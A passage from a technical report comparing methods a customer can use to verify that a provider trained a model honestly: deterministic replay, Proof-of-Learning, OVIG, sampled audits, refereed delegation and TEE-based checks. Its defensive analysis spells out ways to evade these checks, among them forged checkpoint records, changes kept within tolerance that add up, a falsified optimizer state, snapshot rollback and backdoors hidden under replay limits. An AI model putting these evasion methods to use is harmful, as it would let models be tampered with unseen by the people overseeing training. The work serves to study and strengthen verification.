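- To find the rounding rule, they used a number three-quarters as large as the smallest one that survived. The chip returned zero, so it cuts off extra bits rather than rounding to the nearest value.

These tests showed that an Ampere matrix unit adds the first eight products to the running total and then adds the next eight, while a Hopper unit adds all sixteen at once. The team wrote these rules into a simulator, and its results matched those of real chips on all 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. The tests covered the Ampere, Lovelace and Hopper generations and the number formats FP16, BF16 and FP8.

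Speed is a serious problem. On an Apple M4 Pro processor, simulating one product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds. A training step for a model with 8 billion weights on 4,000 tokens needs about as much arithmetic as 1,400 such products, so replaying it would take about 19 hours. Replaying a pretraining step on 4 million tokens would take about two years. Badash and colleagues expect a GPU version to be faster, and a checker may need to replay only a few steps.

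Hawkeye has not yet simulated a whole model, and operations such as attention need more reverse engineering. A checker also has to know the order in which a real kernel combines many small products. The paper says the checker needs to know only which GPU the provider used, but that is true only of a single small product. If the provider's kernels add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, there is no fixed order to imitate, so a checker using Hawkeye still needs the provider's run to be deterministic.

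### Making the order irrelevant

Rhyner and colleagues use the very small number formats that developers have begun to adopt. In the 4-bit format MXFP4, every number in a block is a simple value, such as 1.5 or 3, multiplied by a shared power of two. The products in a sum are therefore whole multiples of some small unit. If their absolute values add up to less than 2²⁴ units, a 32-bit accumulator can hold every partial sum exactly. No partial sum needs rounding, so adding the products in any order gives the same bits on any maker's chips, provided the chips follow a few basic rules.

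Their system, CertiSum, checks this condition during training and uses exact arithmetic to recalculate any result that fails. On educational web text, 24 bits were enough for 99.2% of matrix-product outputs. CertiSum sends attention and nearly all weight-gradient products straight to slower, exact kernels.

The team trained an 8-billion-weight model for 200 steps on an AMD MI350X and an NVIDIA GB200. The weights and optimizer state matched exactly across the two GPUs. When the team used the chipmakers' own software instead, the losses differed from the first step onward, by a median of 0.75% and at one point by 13%. In another test on AMD GPUs, the team changed the number of GPUs and the division of work every 40 steps, and the results were still bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU.

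With large inputs, CertiSum added 11.8–60.5% to the time of a training step compared with a similar 4-bit system that didn't guarantee exact results. Its speed still ranged from about the same as 16-bit training to 1.24 times as fast. This overhead is far lower than OPEN-1B's for the same grade of reproducibility, but the tests used at most four GPUs and lasted only 200 steps. The method also depends on small number formats. With 8-bit floating-point numbers, the quick check would fail more often and more work would move to the slower kernels.

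### How repeatable are TPU runs?

None of these tests used a TPU, so they don't show how well a training run repeats on TPUs under the XLA compiler. RepOps supports NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors, the CertiSum tests used AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and Hawkeye imitates only NVIDIA's matrix units.

The customer should at least keep the compiled program fixed, because a small change elsewhere in the code can alter the results, as Anthropic's 2025 compiler bug showed.

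A customer can also test repeatability directly by running a few hundred steps twice from the same checkpoint, with the same compiled program, seed, data order and arrangement of TPUs, and comparing hashes of the weights and optimizer state. Matching hashes would suggest that this configuration repeats exactly on the same hardware, although two runs can't prove that it always will. A later replay would still need the same type of TPU, which usually means renting from Google again.

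If the hashes differ, the customer can compare the batches and random numbers to see whether the software is at fault. If those match, the difference probably comes from the order of addition or from a faulty chip. A customer who can't remove the difference has to decide how much two honest runs can differ.

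## How much difference a replay may show

If a customer can't make a run repeat exactly, hashes no longer help, and the checker has to compare the weights themselves. The usual method is to start from a recorded checkpoint, replay the next k training steps, and measure how far the result is from the next recorded checkpoint. The checker accepts the interval if

d(θ′, θ) ≤ δ

where θ stands for the recorded weights at the end of the interval, θ′ for the replayed weights, d for a measure of distance and δ for the tolerance. The distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the recorded weights are 0.935 and 0.200 and the replay gives 0.938 and 0.204, the distance is 0.005, and a checker with a tolerance of 0.008 accepts.

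If the tolerance is too small, the checker rejects honest providers whose chips round differently, but if it is too large, a dishonest provider can change the model without being caught.

### Proof-of-Learning

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed the scheme that most later work builds on or attacks. They intended it to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model and to check training done by untrusted machines. In an ownership dispute, the suspect is a thief who has the final weights but no record of the training that produced them.

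The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts this record for the checker, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, so that nobody else can copy it and claim to have been first.

The checker begins with the starting weights, which must look like random draws from the declared distribution or come with a record of their own. Otherwise a thief could present the stolen weights as the starting point. The checker then replays the few intervals in each epoch in which the weights moved furthest. This would catch a thief who trained a new model briefly and then spliced in the stolen weights, because the splice would leave one very large jump in the record. In Jia and colleagues' tests, which had 390 steps per epoch, replaying one random step per epoch would have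 had only a 1 in 390 chance of catching it.

They set δ between two measured distances. The lower one is the largest difference between an honest run and its replay. The upper one is the distance between two finished models that started from different random weights and were trained on the data in different orders. The table gives the lower distance as a share of the upper one, for two image classifiers trained for 78,000 steps.

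| What they repeated | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps, each from a recorded checkpoint | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| The whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The whole run, with PyTorch's deterministic settings | 0.569 | 0.816 |

A replay of the whole run used the same starting weights and the same batches, yet it ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would have. So the checker has to replay short intervals, each from a recorded checkpoint. (The deterministic settings helped much less here than in the later tests by Srivastava and colleagues.)

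Jia and colleagues also suggested a rule of thumb of setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. That seems far too generous if the trainer saves a checkpoint after every step, because a provider could skip a step and record the old weights again, and the error would be only about one update.

They argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. They tried several methods of forgery, including working backwards from the final weights, and each either failed the check or saved no work. They conjectured the general claim but did not prove it.

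### How forgers beat the test

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, published a forgery that required less computation. They altered training examples until the data appeared to produce the checkpoints the forger wanted. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this forgery passed only lenient checks. It succeeded with intervals of 100 steps and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between unrelated models, but failed when they cut both figures tenfold.

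Fang and colleagues, a team that included all seven inventors of Proof-of-Learning, then found simpler attacks. In one, the forger fills the record with checkpoints evenly spaced on a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones, and declares a learning rate close to zero. The recorded weights move by less than δ in each interval, and the checker's replay barely changes them, so the two results are always within δ of each other. The forger does no training, and the data can be random. With the tolerance set at 0.008 times the distance between unrelated models, the forgery passed even when the checker replayed every interval.

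Another attack exploits the rule of replaying only the largest updates. A forger who knows that the checker will replay five updates per epoch makes five large, genuine ones and invents the rest. Jia and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested also replaying some random updates.

The straight-line forgery works for a different reason. The checker looks only at whether two results are close together, and closeness isn't the same as correctness. To stop it, Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the update:

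‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

Here g is the recorded change in the weights over an interval, g′ is the replayed change, and the bars denote length. Suppose g has length 0.004 and g′ has length 0.000001. A fixed tolerance of 0.008 accepts this pair, but the relative rule with α = 1 allows a difference of only 0.000001 and rejects the pair. At that setting, the rule stopped every attack known at the time, but it is still loose for ordinary updates because g and g′ can point almost 60 degrees apart. Honest updates are usually much larger than the fixed δ, so a checker would do better to apply both limits.

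The straight-line forgery relies on the forger choosing the learning rate and data, so it would not work against a cloud customer who specifies both and replays the interval with them. The replay would move the weights by a normal amount and end far from the forged checkpoint. But a provider that uses the specified learning rate and data can still record any weights within δ of the honest result.

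### Small deviations that add up

Suppose a model has a single weight and training has converged, so honest training over an interval leaves the weight unchanged. The tolerance is 0.008 times the distance between two unrelated models. The provider wants to move the weight from 1.000 to 2.000.

| Interval | Recorded start | Honest replay gives | Provider records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
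| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 1.008 | 1.008 | 1.016 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 1.016 | 1.016 | 1.024 | 0.008 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 125 | 1.992 | 1.992 | 2.000 | 0.008 |

The checker has replayed all 125 intervals and accepted every one, but the model is now as far from the honest one as an unrelated model would be. Each replay starts from a recorded checkpoint that already contains the earlier deviations, so the checker never measures their total. Replaying the whole run from the beginning wouldn't reveal it either, because honest runs can drift almost as far apart.

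Real training may counteract the push. If each interval pulls the weight a tenth of the way back to 1.000, a displacement x becomes 0.9x + 0.008 and stops growing at 0.08, which is ten times the tolerance but far below 1. In general, the displacement settles at δ divided by the fraction pulled back in each interval, so the provider can move a weight furthest where ordinary training barely pulls it back. A backdoor with a rare trigger may be such a case, because ordinary batches don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened one of their backdoors, but only slowly.

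### Different data, nearly the same step

A tolerance also leaves some doubt about which data the provider used. A training step depends on the average gradient over a batch, and very different batches can have almost the same average.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used this to fake the removal of a training example. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and picked steps whose batches contained a particular image. For each step, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one that most closely reproduced the recorded weights. With 1,000 images per batch, the error was about one part in a million. It stayed below one in ten thousand even when they drew the replacement batches from a fixed set of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the data.

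They could therefore rewrite the record to omit the image without changing the model. They say a successful replay shows only that a step is plausible. They did not present this as an attack on Proof-of-Learning, which assumes the thief doesn't have the original record.

This matters most to an outsider who wants to know whether a developer trained on certain data. A customer who fixed the batches in advance is at less risk, because a substitute batch that passes must give nearly the same weights as the right one. But the replay doesn't prove to the customer that the provider read every example.

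### Comparing gradients instead of weights

OVIG, the system that Su and colleagues built, replaces the single distance between weights with a more detailed comparison of gradients. The checker replays an interval and computes the gradient at both the replayed and the recorded weights for the end of the interval, using the same batch. It then compares the two gradients number by number.

Gradients are useful here because they reflect how much a change in the weights matters to the loss. If the weights differ by a small amount Δ, the gradients differ by roughly HΔ, where H is the curvature of the loss. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one weight and 0.001 for another. Moving either weight by 0.01 produces the same distance between the weights, but it changes the gradient by 1 in the first case and by 0.00001 in the second.

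OVIG also checks the differences at fixed percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, because a single number could hide a large change in a few places. The checker sorts the differences by size and reads the value at each of these percentiles, both for the absolute differences and for the differences relative to the gradient's size. The interval passes only if every value is within the boundary for its percentile.

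To set the limit on how much a replay may differ, Su and colleagues ran honest training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, and recorded the largest differences between runs. They then tripled those differences to leave a margin for honest variation. The calibration can be short because differences between honest runs were largest early in training.

They tested four shortcuts that a provider might take:

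- leaving out a tenth of each batch
- reusing a gradient from an earlier step
- computing in 16-bit numbers when the order said 32-bit
- altering the input, in some cases by a single token

The tests covered a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator, with intervals of 1 to 4,000 steps. In these tests, every attack failed and the checker rejected no honest interval. With one-step intervals, the attacks exceeded the boundary by average factors of roughly 700 to more than 2 million. A provider that takes one of these shortcuts is very unlikely to pass a replay.

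In a harder test, the attacker was a provider who knew the boundary. The provider added a second gradient to the honest one to push the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen input, and made the push as strong as it could without failing the check. Su and colleagues made the attack easier by picking 100 inputs on which each model was already close to the wrong answer. Without a check, the attack changed 86% of the chosen answers from Qwen3-4B and all of those from the two classifiers, but with OVIG it changed none.

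A fixed limit on the distance between weights, as in Proof-of-Learning, did much worse than OVIG. The table shows how often the same attack succeeded against that limit. Its success rate against OVIG was 0% in every case.

| Steps per interval | Text classifier (BERT-large) | Qwen3-4B | Image classifier (ResNet-152) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
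| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the older approach, because it didn't include the relative tolerance that Fang and colleagues recommended.

The effects of attacks that stayed within OVIG's boundary could still accumulate over many training steps. Over 100 steps, the strongest permitted attack raised Qwen3-4B's score for the wrong answer by about 0.000003, compared with 0.6 for the unchecked attack. If the effect grew in proportion over a million steps, it would reach about 0.03, which would rarely be enough to change an answer. OVIG therefore seems to leave very little room for this kind of attack, though a different attack might have a larger effect within the same boundary.

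### False alarms and costs

Before tripling the boundary, Su and colleagues calibrated it on 100 steps and tested it on the next 3,000 honest ones. In the worst case, the checker wrongly rejected 13 of them, or 0.433%.

The tripled boundary also worked fairly well on jobs other than the one used for calibration. Moving to a different GPU caused no false rejections. The worst result came from changing the dataset. A boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals of general instruction data.

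In OVIG, a provider that fails a single interval loses its payment and part of its deposit. If a checker replays 25 intervals and each has an independent 1.1% chance of failing, an honest provider would fail about 24% of the time. Su and colleagues assume a 0.5% chance for the whole job when they set the deposit. Customers should therefore calibrate on their own data and, after a narrow failure, replay more of the run before accusing the provider.

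With an audit rate of 5%, intervals of 2,000 steps and a committee of five checkers, OVIG added 14.3% to the computation of unverified training. This figure excludes calibration and seems low, since five checkers who each replay 5% of the steps would together replay the equivalent of a quarter of the run. A customer who checks alone needs to replay each chosen interval only once.

The cost estimate is for a small job, fine-tuning about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's 4 billion weights for a million steps, with 46 gigabytes of checkpoints. Training all the weights of an 8-billion-weight model with AdamW and saving 500 full checkpoints at 32 bits per number would require about 48 terabytes of storage.

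### What OVIG leaves out

Su and colleagues claim only to catch deviations that show up in the gradients, and some might not. According to the curvature formula, if the loss on the checker's batch is almost flat in some direction, a provider can move the weights a long way in that direction and barely change the gradient. A backdoor that reacts only to a secret trigger might have almost no effect on the gradient from a batch without the trigger. The adaptive attack didn't test this kind of backdoor, because it changed the model's answers to ordinary inputs.

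The result for altered inputs is more encouraging because it suggests that a replay can expose poisoned data while the model is learning from it. But a few poisoned documents in a pretraining batch of 4 million tokens would make up a much smaller share of the batch than the altered inputs did in these tests.

OVIG's analysis also excludes attacks on the optimizer state. In the one-weight model from the start of this report, an honest step leaves the weight at 0.935 and the running average of gradients at 0.65. A provider could attack this model by recording the correct weight but writing 5.00 for the average. Comparing gradients would not reveal the false average, because the gradient depends only on the weight. If the next gradient is 0.20, an honest step would lower the weight to about 0.857, but a step from the false average lowers it to 0.465. A checker who replays that step from the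 recorded state also gets 0.465.

The customer can fix this by also comparing the optimizer state at the end of each interval. OVIG's procedure includes a consistency check for this, but Su and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker, and their cost estimate used a simple optimizer that keeps no state. The customer would also need to work out a tolerance for the optimizer state.

OVIG also assumes that most of the checkers are honest. If three checkers in a committee of five collude with the provider, they can approve anything. The assumption is necessary when paid strangers do the checking, but a customer who replays the intervals on a trusted machine does not need it.

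### Why a measured boundary is not a proof

A security proof would cover every deviation that an attacker could compute, under stated assumptions. A measured boundary describes only the honest runs that people have tried, on particular chips with particular software. It has been useful against the dishonest runs tested so far, but an attacker is free to look for others. Proof-of-Learning withstood its inventors' own attacks in 2021, but other researchers had forged it by August. Su and colleagues tested OVIG much harder, with an attacker who knew the rules, but their evidence is also limited to the attacks they tried, and they say that OVIG is not a universal proof of correct execution.

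Better measurements alone wouldn't solve the problem. Fang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts any required share of honest steps. But nobody knows how to calculate it, because the noise depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights. Even if it were known, an attacker might find a harmful change that fits within it. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed resistance to forgery among the unsolved problems of Proof-of-Learning.

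A successful replay shows that the recorded end of an interval is close to what the ordered steps produce from its recorded start. This is strong evidence against skipped work, undeclared low precision and any chip fault large enough to exceed the allowed difference. If a provider deliberately makes small changes, replay limits the change in each interval but not necessarily the total. A checker who replays many intervals could look for a steady change in one direction by adding up the signed differences. Ordinary rounding errors should mostly cancel, although chips that always round towards zero might leave a bias.

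Exact repetition avoids the problem, because a tolerance of zero leaves no differences to add up. In tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, it added less than 10% to the time of each step on the same type of hardware. A customer who can get the same chips for the replay should generally accept the extra time rather than rely on a tolerance.

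## Checking a few steps instead of the whole run

Replaying every training step takes about as much computation as the original run, so a checker normally replays only a sample. This works only if the provider can't tell in advance which steps the checker will choose. Otherwise, the provider could carry out those steps properly and cheat on the rest.

### Fixing the record before the draw

Commit-then-challenge protocols hide which steps will be checked until the provider has committed to a record of the whole run. During training, the provider writes a record of each step, containing hashes of the batch and of the states before and after the step. Each record also contains the hash of the previous record, so altering one changes every later hash. After the last step, the provider sends the customer the final hash, which commits the provider to the whole chain. The customer then picks some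 steps at random. The provider hands over the saved states and batches for those steps, and the customer checks them against the committed hashes and replays the steps.

Suppose the customer announced step 417 after the run but before the provider had committed to anything. The provider could take its recorded state before step 417, run that step honestly and record the result. The mismatch would then move to step 418, which the customer would not replay. In OVIG, the gradient-comparison system, Su and colleagues have the provider publish its commitment before the sampling for the same reason.

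The sampled segments must also come from the run that produced the delivered model. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a trainer could commit to honest segments from one run and deliver the model from another. To rule this out, the customer checks that the hash at the end of each segment matches the hash at the start of the next, and that the final hash matches the delivered model's. Comparing hashes takes almost no compute, so the customer can do this for the whole run.

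A customer who does the checking alone can draw the steps at random in private. If outsiders also have to trust the draw, it needs a public source of randomness. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that uses a beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. The draw depends on the record's final hash and the first number published after the provider has sealed the record. The provider must not be able to prepare several records and submit the one with the most convenient draw. The prototype used locally generated random numbers instead of the beacon.

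If the segments to check are chosen only at the end of the run, the trainer must keep every checkpoint until then. Nguyen and colleagues' system, SciCheck, has the trainer commit after each epoch, learn which of that epoch's segments to keep, and delete the others. This reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 in their tests. However, the total number of segments drawn was fixed, so once all of them had been drawn, a trainer could fabricate the rest of the run without risk. Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing each segment independently with the same probability, so that the trainer learns nothing about later draws from earlier ones. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training ends where possible, because a trainer can learn the customer's habits from early audits.

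Keeping the record can add little to training time. When Xia, Xu and Wang fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights, hashing the state and committing to it added less than 1% to each step. They trained only a small set of added weights, though, and hashing a full model takes longer. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-weight model on an ordinary processor. In the ReplayAudit tests, making the run repeat exactly added more time than keeping the record. It slowed the 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the texts. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown for a model of that size, so the effect evidently varies a good deal with the software and the GPU.

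### The chance of catching a bad step

Suppose the customer replays each step with probability p, the audit rate, and that a bad step always fails when replayed. The customer misses one particular bad step with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, the customer misses all k bad steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Bad steps in the run | Chance of catching at least one at an audit rate of 1% |
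|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 250 | 92% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The ten altered steps in the earlier thought experiment would therefore go undetected about nine times in ten. The 250 poisoned documents that were enough for a backdoor, scattered over 250 steps, would go undetected only 8% of the time, if a replay can detect a single poisoned document in a large batch. An exact replay can, but one that allows a tolerance may not.

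The length of the run doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects how many steps the customer has to replay. At an audit rate of 1%, that is 1,000 steps for a 100,000-step run and 10,000 for a million-step run.

A customer worried only about large-scale cheating can replay far fewer segments. If a provider fabricates a tenth of the run, each randomly chosen segment has a 10% chance of exposing it, and 29 segments give a 95% chance of catching the provider, however long the run is. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on small models, replaying ten segments per run. By the same calculation, at most 35% of such runs should pass. The actual share was between 31% and 49%, depending on the type of model. The excess was mostly due to chance in which segments were selected, but one run passed because 35 of the 50 steps in a fabricated segment were genuine and the error was small enough to fall within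 a loose tolerance.

The number k has to count the units the customer can sample, which may be longer than single steps. If the provider saves a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, the customer samples whole intervals of 1,000 steps. A provider could then put 299 bad steps in one interval, and a customer who replays 1% of the intervals would have a 1% chance of catching them, instead of the 95% chance from sampling steps individually. More frequent checkpoints reduce this problem but take up more storage.

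### One harmful step

Random sampling is weakest against a provider that tampers with only one step, which may be all it needs. To have a 95% chance of catching that step, the customer would have to replay 95% of the run. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, the chance of drawing one particular segment was between 1.5% and 12%.

Replaying the largest updates as well, as in Proof-of-Learning, would catch a sudden jump to different weights. ReplayAudit extends this idea by ranking steps according to how much the loss changed and how far the weights moved. It uses about four-fifths of its checks on the top 15% of steps and chooses the rest at random.

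Xia, Xu and Wang tried this on 200-step fine-tuning runs in which they had altered five steps. When the altered steps used four times the specified learning rate, three of the five fell in the top 15%. Nineteen checks then gave a 90% chance of picking an altered step, compared with 74 for random sampling. When the altered steps skipped the update instead, two of the three runs had none of them in the top 15%, and a 90% chance took 92 checks. So targeted sampling can be worse than random sampling if the customer guesses wrongly about how the provider cheats. The researchers calculated these numbers using their knowledge of which steps were altered, which a customer wouldn't have.

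The provider reports the figures used for the ranking, so it could report normal-looking figures for a bad step. A replay would reveal the false figures, but only if the customer happened to draw that step. In one test, the checker drew a step whose update had a reported size of zero, calculated the size as about 0.085 and rejected the run.

Jin and colleagues argue that even a small chance of being caught is a deterrent, because one detection would permanently destroy trust in the provider. The risk does build up with repeated cheating. If a provider alters one step in each of 100 jobs, and every customer replays 1% of the steps, the provider has a 63% chance of being caught at least once. Like the deposit in OVIG, this risk deters a company but not an intruder with a single target. To catch a single bad step reliably, a customer needs to have every step replayed.

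### Two providers and a weak referee

Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues, has two or more providers run the whole job. If their final hashes match, the customer accepts the model. If the hashes differ, at least one provider is wrong, and a referee with little computing power, who can be the customer, works out which. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum had earlier developed this approach, called refereed delegation, for ordinary computer programs.

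If two providers start from the same checkpoint and end with different ones, the referee can find the step where they diverged by bisection. In a run of a million steps, it first asks both for their hash at step 500,000. If the hashes match, the providers diverged later, and if not, they diverged at that step or earlier. Each round halves the range, so about 20 rounds are enough to find the step.

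Verde uses fewer rounds, with up to about 100 hashes in each, and would need three for a million steps. The providers save 100 checkpoints during training and rerun only the disputed stretch to produce more closely spaced ones, which adds less than 1.1% to their work. Saving the weights of an 8-billion-weight model at 100 checkpoints takes a few terabytes.

A single step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee. Each step consists of many smaller operations in a known order, so each provider sends a hash of each operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation where the providers' hashes differ and settles only that one, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

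In the earlier example of a model with one weight, the correct new weight is 0.935, and a provider that lost the running average of gradients gets 0.98. The two providers first differ at the operation that multiplies the old average by 0.9, because one used 0.50 as the input and the other used zero. The referee asks each provider for a Merkle proof that its input is in the starting checkpoint, which both had already agreed on, and only the honest provider can supply one. If they had agreed on the inputs but not on the output, the referee would do the multiplication itself. If they had disagreed about which operation came next, it would check the customer's specification of the model.

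If at least one provider is honest, the customer gets the right result, even if another altered only one step in a million. Sampling can't guarantee this at any affordable audit rate. The method requires at least two full runs, and honest providers must produce identical bits, which requires something like RepOps when their chips differ. Arun and colleagues put the total cost at less than ten times that of an ordinary run.

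The referee intervenes only when the providers' results differ, so two providers that collude can return the same altered model and the customer will accept it. If all the providers are dishonest but return different models, the referee exposes all but one and accepts the remaining provider's incorrect model.

Providers can also return the same wrong result without colluding. Arun and colleagues warn about providers that rent from the same data centre, where one intruder or dishonest operator could alter both runs. A bug in a shared compiler or driver could also cause the same error in both. Random chip faults are much less worrying, because two defective chips are unlikely to make the same error at the same point. Verde would detect such a fault and identify the operation that went wrong.

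A customer who uses this method should therefore choose providers that don't share an owner, a building or, if possible, a type of chip. The customer should also collect every provider's final hash before revealing any of them, so that no provider can skip the work and copy another's hash.

### A checking program on the provider's machine

Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) replays about 1% of the steps on the training machine during the run, so nobody has to store a full checkpoint for every step. A checking program on that machine writes a record before and after each step. It then computes a number between 0 and 1 from the record and replays the step if the number is below 0.01. The customer or an outsider later checks the resulting certificate.

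Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program records a much smaller sketch of them. It multiplies each weight matrix by a set of fixed random directions and hashes the results. Suppose the weights are 0.935 and 0.200 and the only direction is (0.6, 0.8). The sketch is

0.6 × 0.935 + 0.8 × 0.200 = 0.721

Changing either weight alone changes the sketch. Keeping it at 0.721 requires changing both, for example to 1.335 and −0.100. With l directions, any change to a row of weights that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 weights. Tampering therefore either changes the sketch or alters many weights, which spot checks can find more easily.

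The program also hashes each batch and every short sequence of tokens within it, so anyone with the certificate can check whether a particular passage was in the declared training data.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest model, on two H100s, took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This was a favourable case, because the program could copy data while the GPUs were busy communicating. When the researchers added, removed or replaced training text at random points in a run, the program detected the changes about as often as the sampling formula predicts.

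For some changes to the weights, the proven guarantee is weaker than the formula implies. When the program replays a step, it compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight. If a change leaves the sketch and the optimizer state correct, only that one weight can reveal it. A change to a tenth of the weights would then have a 0.1% chance of detection at each bad step instead of 1%, and the chance of catching the provider would reach 95% only after about 3,000 bad steps. Such changes may be hard to exploit in practice. Liu and Sharma used an optimizer to search for harmful changes that the sketch of a 100-million-weight model would miss, and the sketch detected all the altered models they reported.

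They also say that a cheating trainer would need about 100 full training runs, on average, to get one past a 1% audit rate. That figure holds for a run with about 459 bad steps, but a run with only one bad step would pass 99% of the time.

For a cloud customer, a more serious problem is that the checking program runs on the suspect's machine. It holds the keys that sign the certificate, and anyone who extracted them could sign a false one. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the program, scrambling its code so that people who can run and read it still can't easily find the keys or alter its behaviour. They assume that the attacker can't do either. Their only evidence is a small exercise in which an AI coding agent, given the software, failed to produce a false certificate in eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security audit, and they describe some of the other protections as "best-effort".

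They also assume an attacker with user-level control of the machine, whereas a cloud provider controls the host underneath. The provider might not need to break the obfuscation. In principle, it could save a snapshot of the virtual machine before a dishonest step and wait to see whether the program starts a replay. If so, it could restore the snapshot, which would return the program's secret keys to their earlier state along with everything else, and carry out the step honestly. Sending each record straight to the customer wouldn't help if the provider held it back until it knew whether the step would be replayed.

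Liu and Sharma's proofs assume a stronger alternative, in which the checking program runs inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof of what it has done, but their speed measurements are for the obfuscated version. A customer could also put the program in a TEE, although a provider might attack that too. A customer who distrusts the provider would be safer receiving the records first, then privately drawing steps at random and replaying them on another machine. The provider would then have to store many more checkpoints, which Training Witnesses was designed to avoid.

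### Replaying blocks of layers inside a TEE

AFTUNE, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, is for customers of fine-tuning services who never receive the weights and so can't replay the training themselves. The customer chooses parts of the run, and a TEE on the provider's side replays them. The training runs on ordinary GPUs outside the TEE.

The TEE used to test AFTUNE had only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little to train a large model. AFTUNE therefore divides the run into blocks, such as four neighbouring layers over eight training steps. The provider saves and commits to the values that enter and leave each block, including the gradients passed backwards. The TEE loads one block, recomputes it and compares the results within a tolerance. The output of one block is the input of the next, so checking every block would check the whole run.

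Keeping these records made training Llama-3.1-8B 21% slower with a simple optimizer and 33% slower with AdamW. With AdamW, the records for 2,048 examples were 207 gigabytes. At that rate, one pass over the 20,000 examples in the earlier fine-tuning job would produce about 2 terabytes. Replaying a block in the TEE took 48 seconds with the simple optimizer and 83 seconds with AdamW.

Jin and colleagues calculated the chance of detecting several kinds of cheating in the 2,048-example job, assuming that the provider would tamper with as few blocks as it could.

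| What the provider does | Share of all blocks that the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Poisons a tenth of the examples | 20%, chosen at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons a tenth of the examples | 10%, all from the layers that take in the data | 97.8% |
| Alters a tenth of the weights in one step | 50% | 50.0% |

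The 97.8% is high because this job is short. It has only 16 blocks that take in data, and checking 10% of all the blocks is enough to cover most of those 16. The last row shows the single harmful step again. This tampering fits inside one block, so the chance of catching it equals the share of blocks that the customer checks.

Like any inexact replay, a comparison within a tolerance lets the provider make small changes undetected. Jin and colleagues found that planting a backdoor by editing the weights required changes far larger than the rounding differences between the GPU and the TEE. But they measured edits made all at once, and a provider might spread the same edit over many blocks to keep each change within the tolerance.

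AFTUNE also assumes that the TEE is secure. A provider that can forge attestation reports, as researchers have done with Intel hardware since 2025, could report that every block had passed. Customers who receive the weights can avoid this risk by replaying the blocks on their own machines.

### Testing what the model remembers

Some checks don't involve repeating any training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, wanted a trainer to be able to prove which data had produced a model, which they call proof of training data. Their main test relies on the fact that a language model is slightly better at predicting text it has just been trained on than similar text it has never seen. They measure this with

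M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where d is a piece of training text and W is a checkpoint. Suppose the loss on unseen text is 3.2. Before the model trains on a passage, its loss on the passage is also about 3.2, so M is near zero. If the loss on the passage is 3.0 at the next checkpoint, M has risen to 0.2. The effect then fades as training continues. A checker can therefore test whether M jumps at the checkpoint where the record says the model trained on the passage.

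In tests on GPT-2, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, Choi and colleagues sampled 1% of the training data. The checks took 1.3% as much computation as the training. They caught fake checkpoints interpolated linearly between two real ones, and segments in which the trainer had secretly skipped as little as 5% of the data. The test doesn't need the same chips as the original run, because the checker only measures losses. But the effect seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

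The memory test can't detect data that the provider adds, because the checker doesn't know which text to test. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared text to one segment of a run, the test showed no difference, but the weights moved further than usual, and replaying the segment revealed the addition. A provider could hide the unusual movement by skipping some of the declared data at the same time. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, even with replay, and can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

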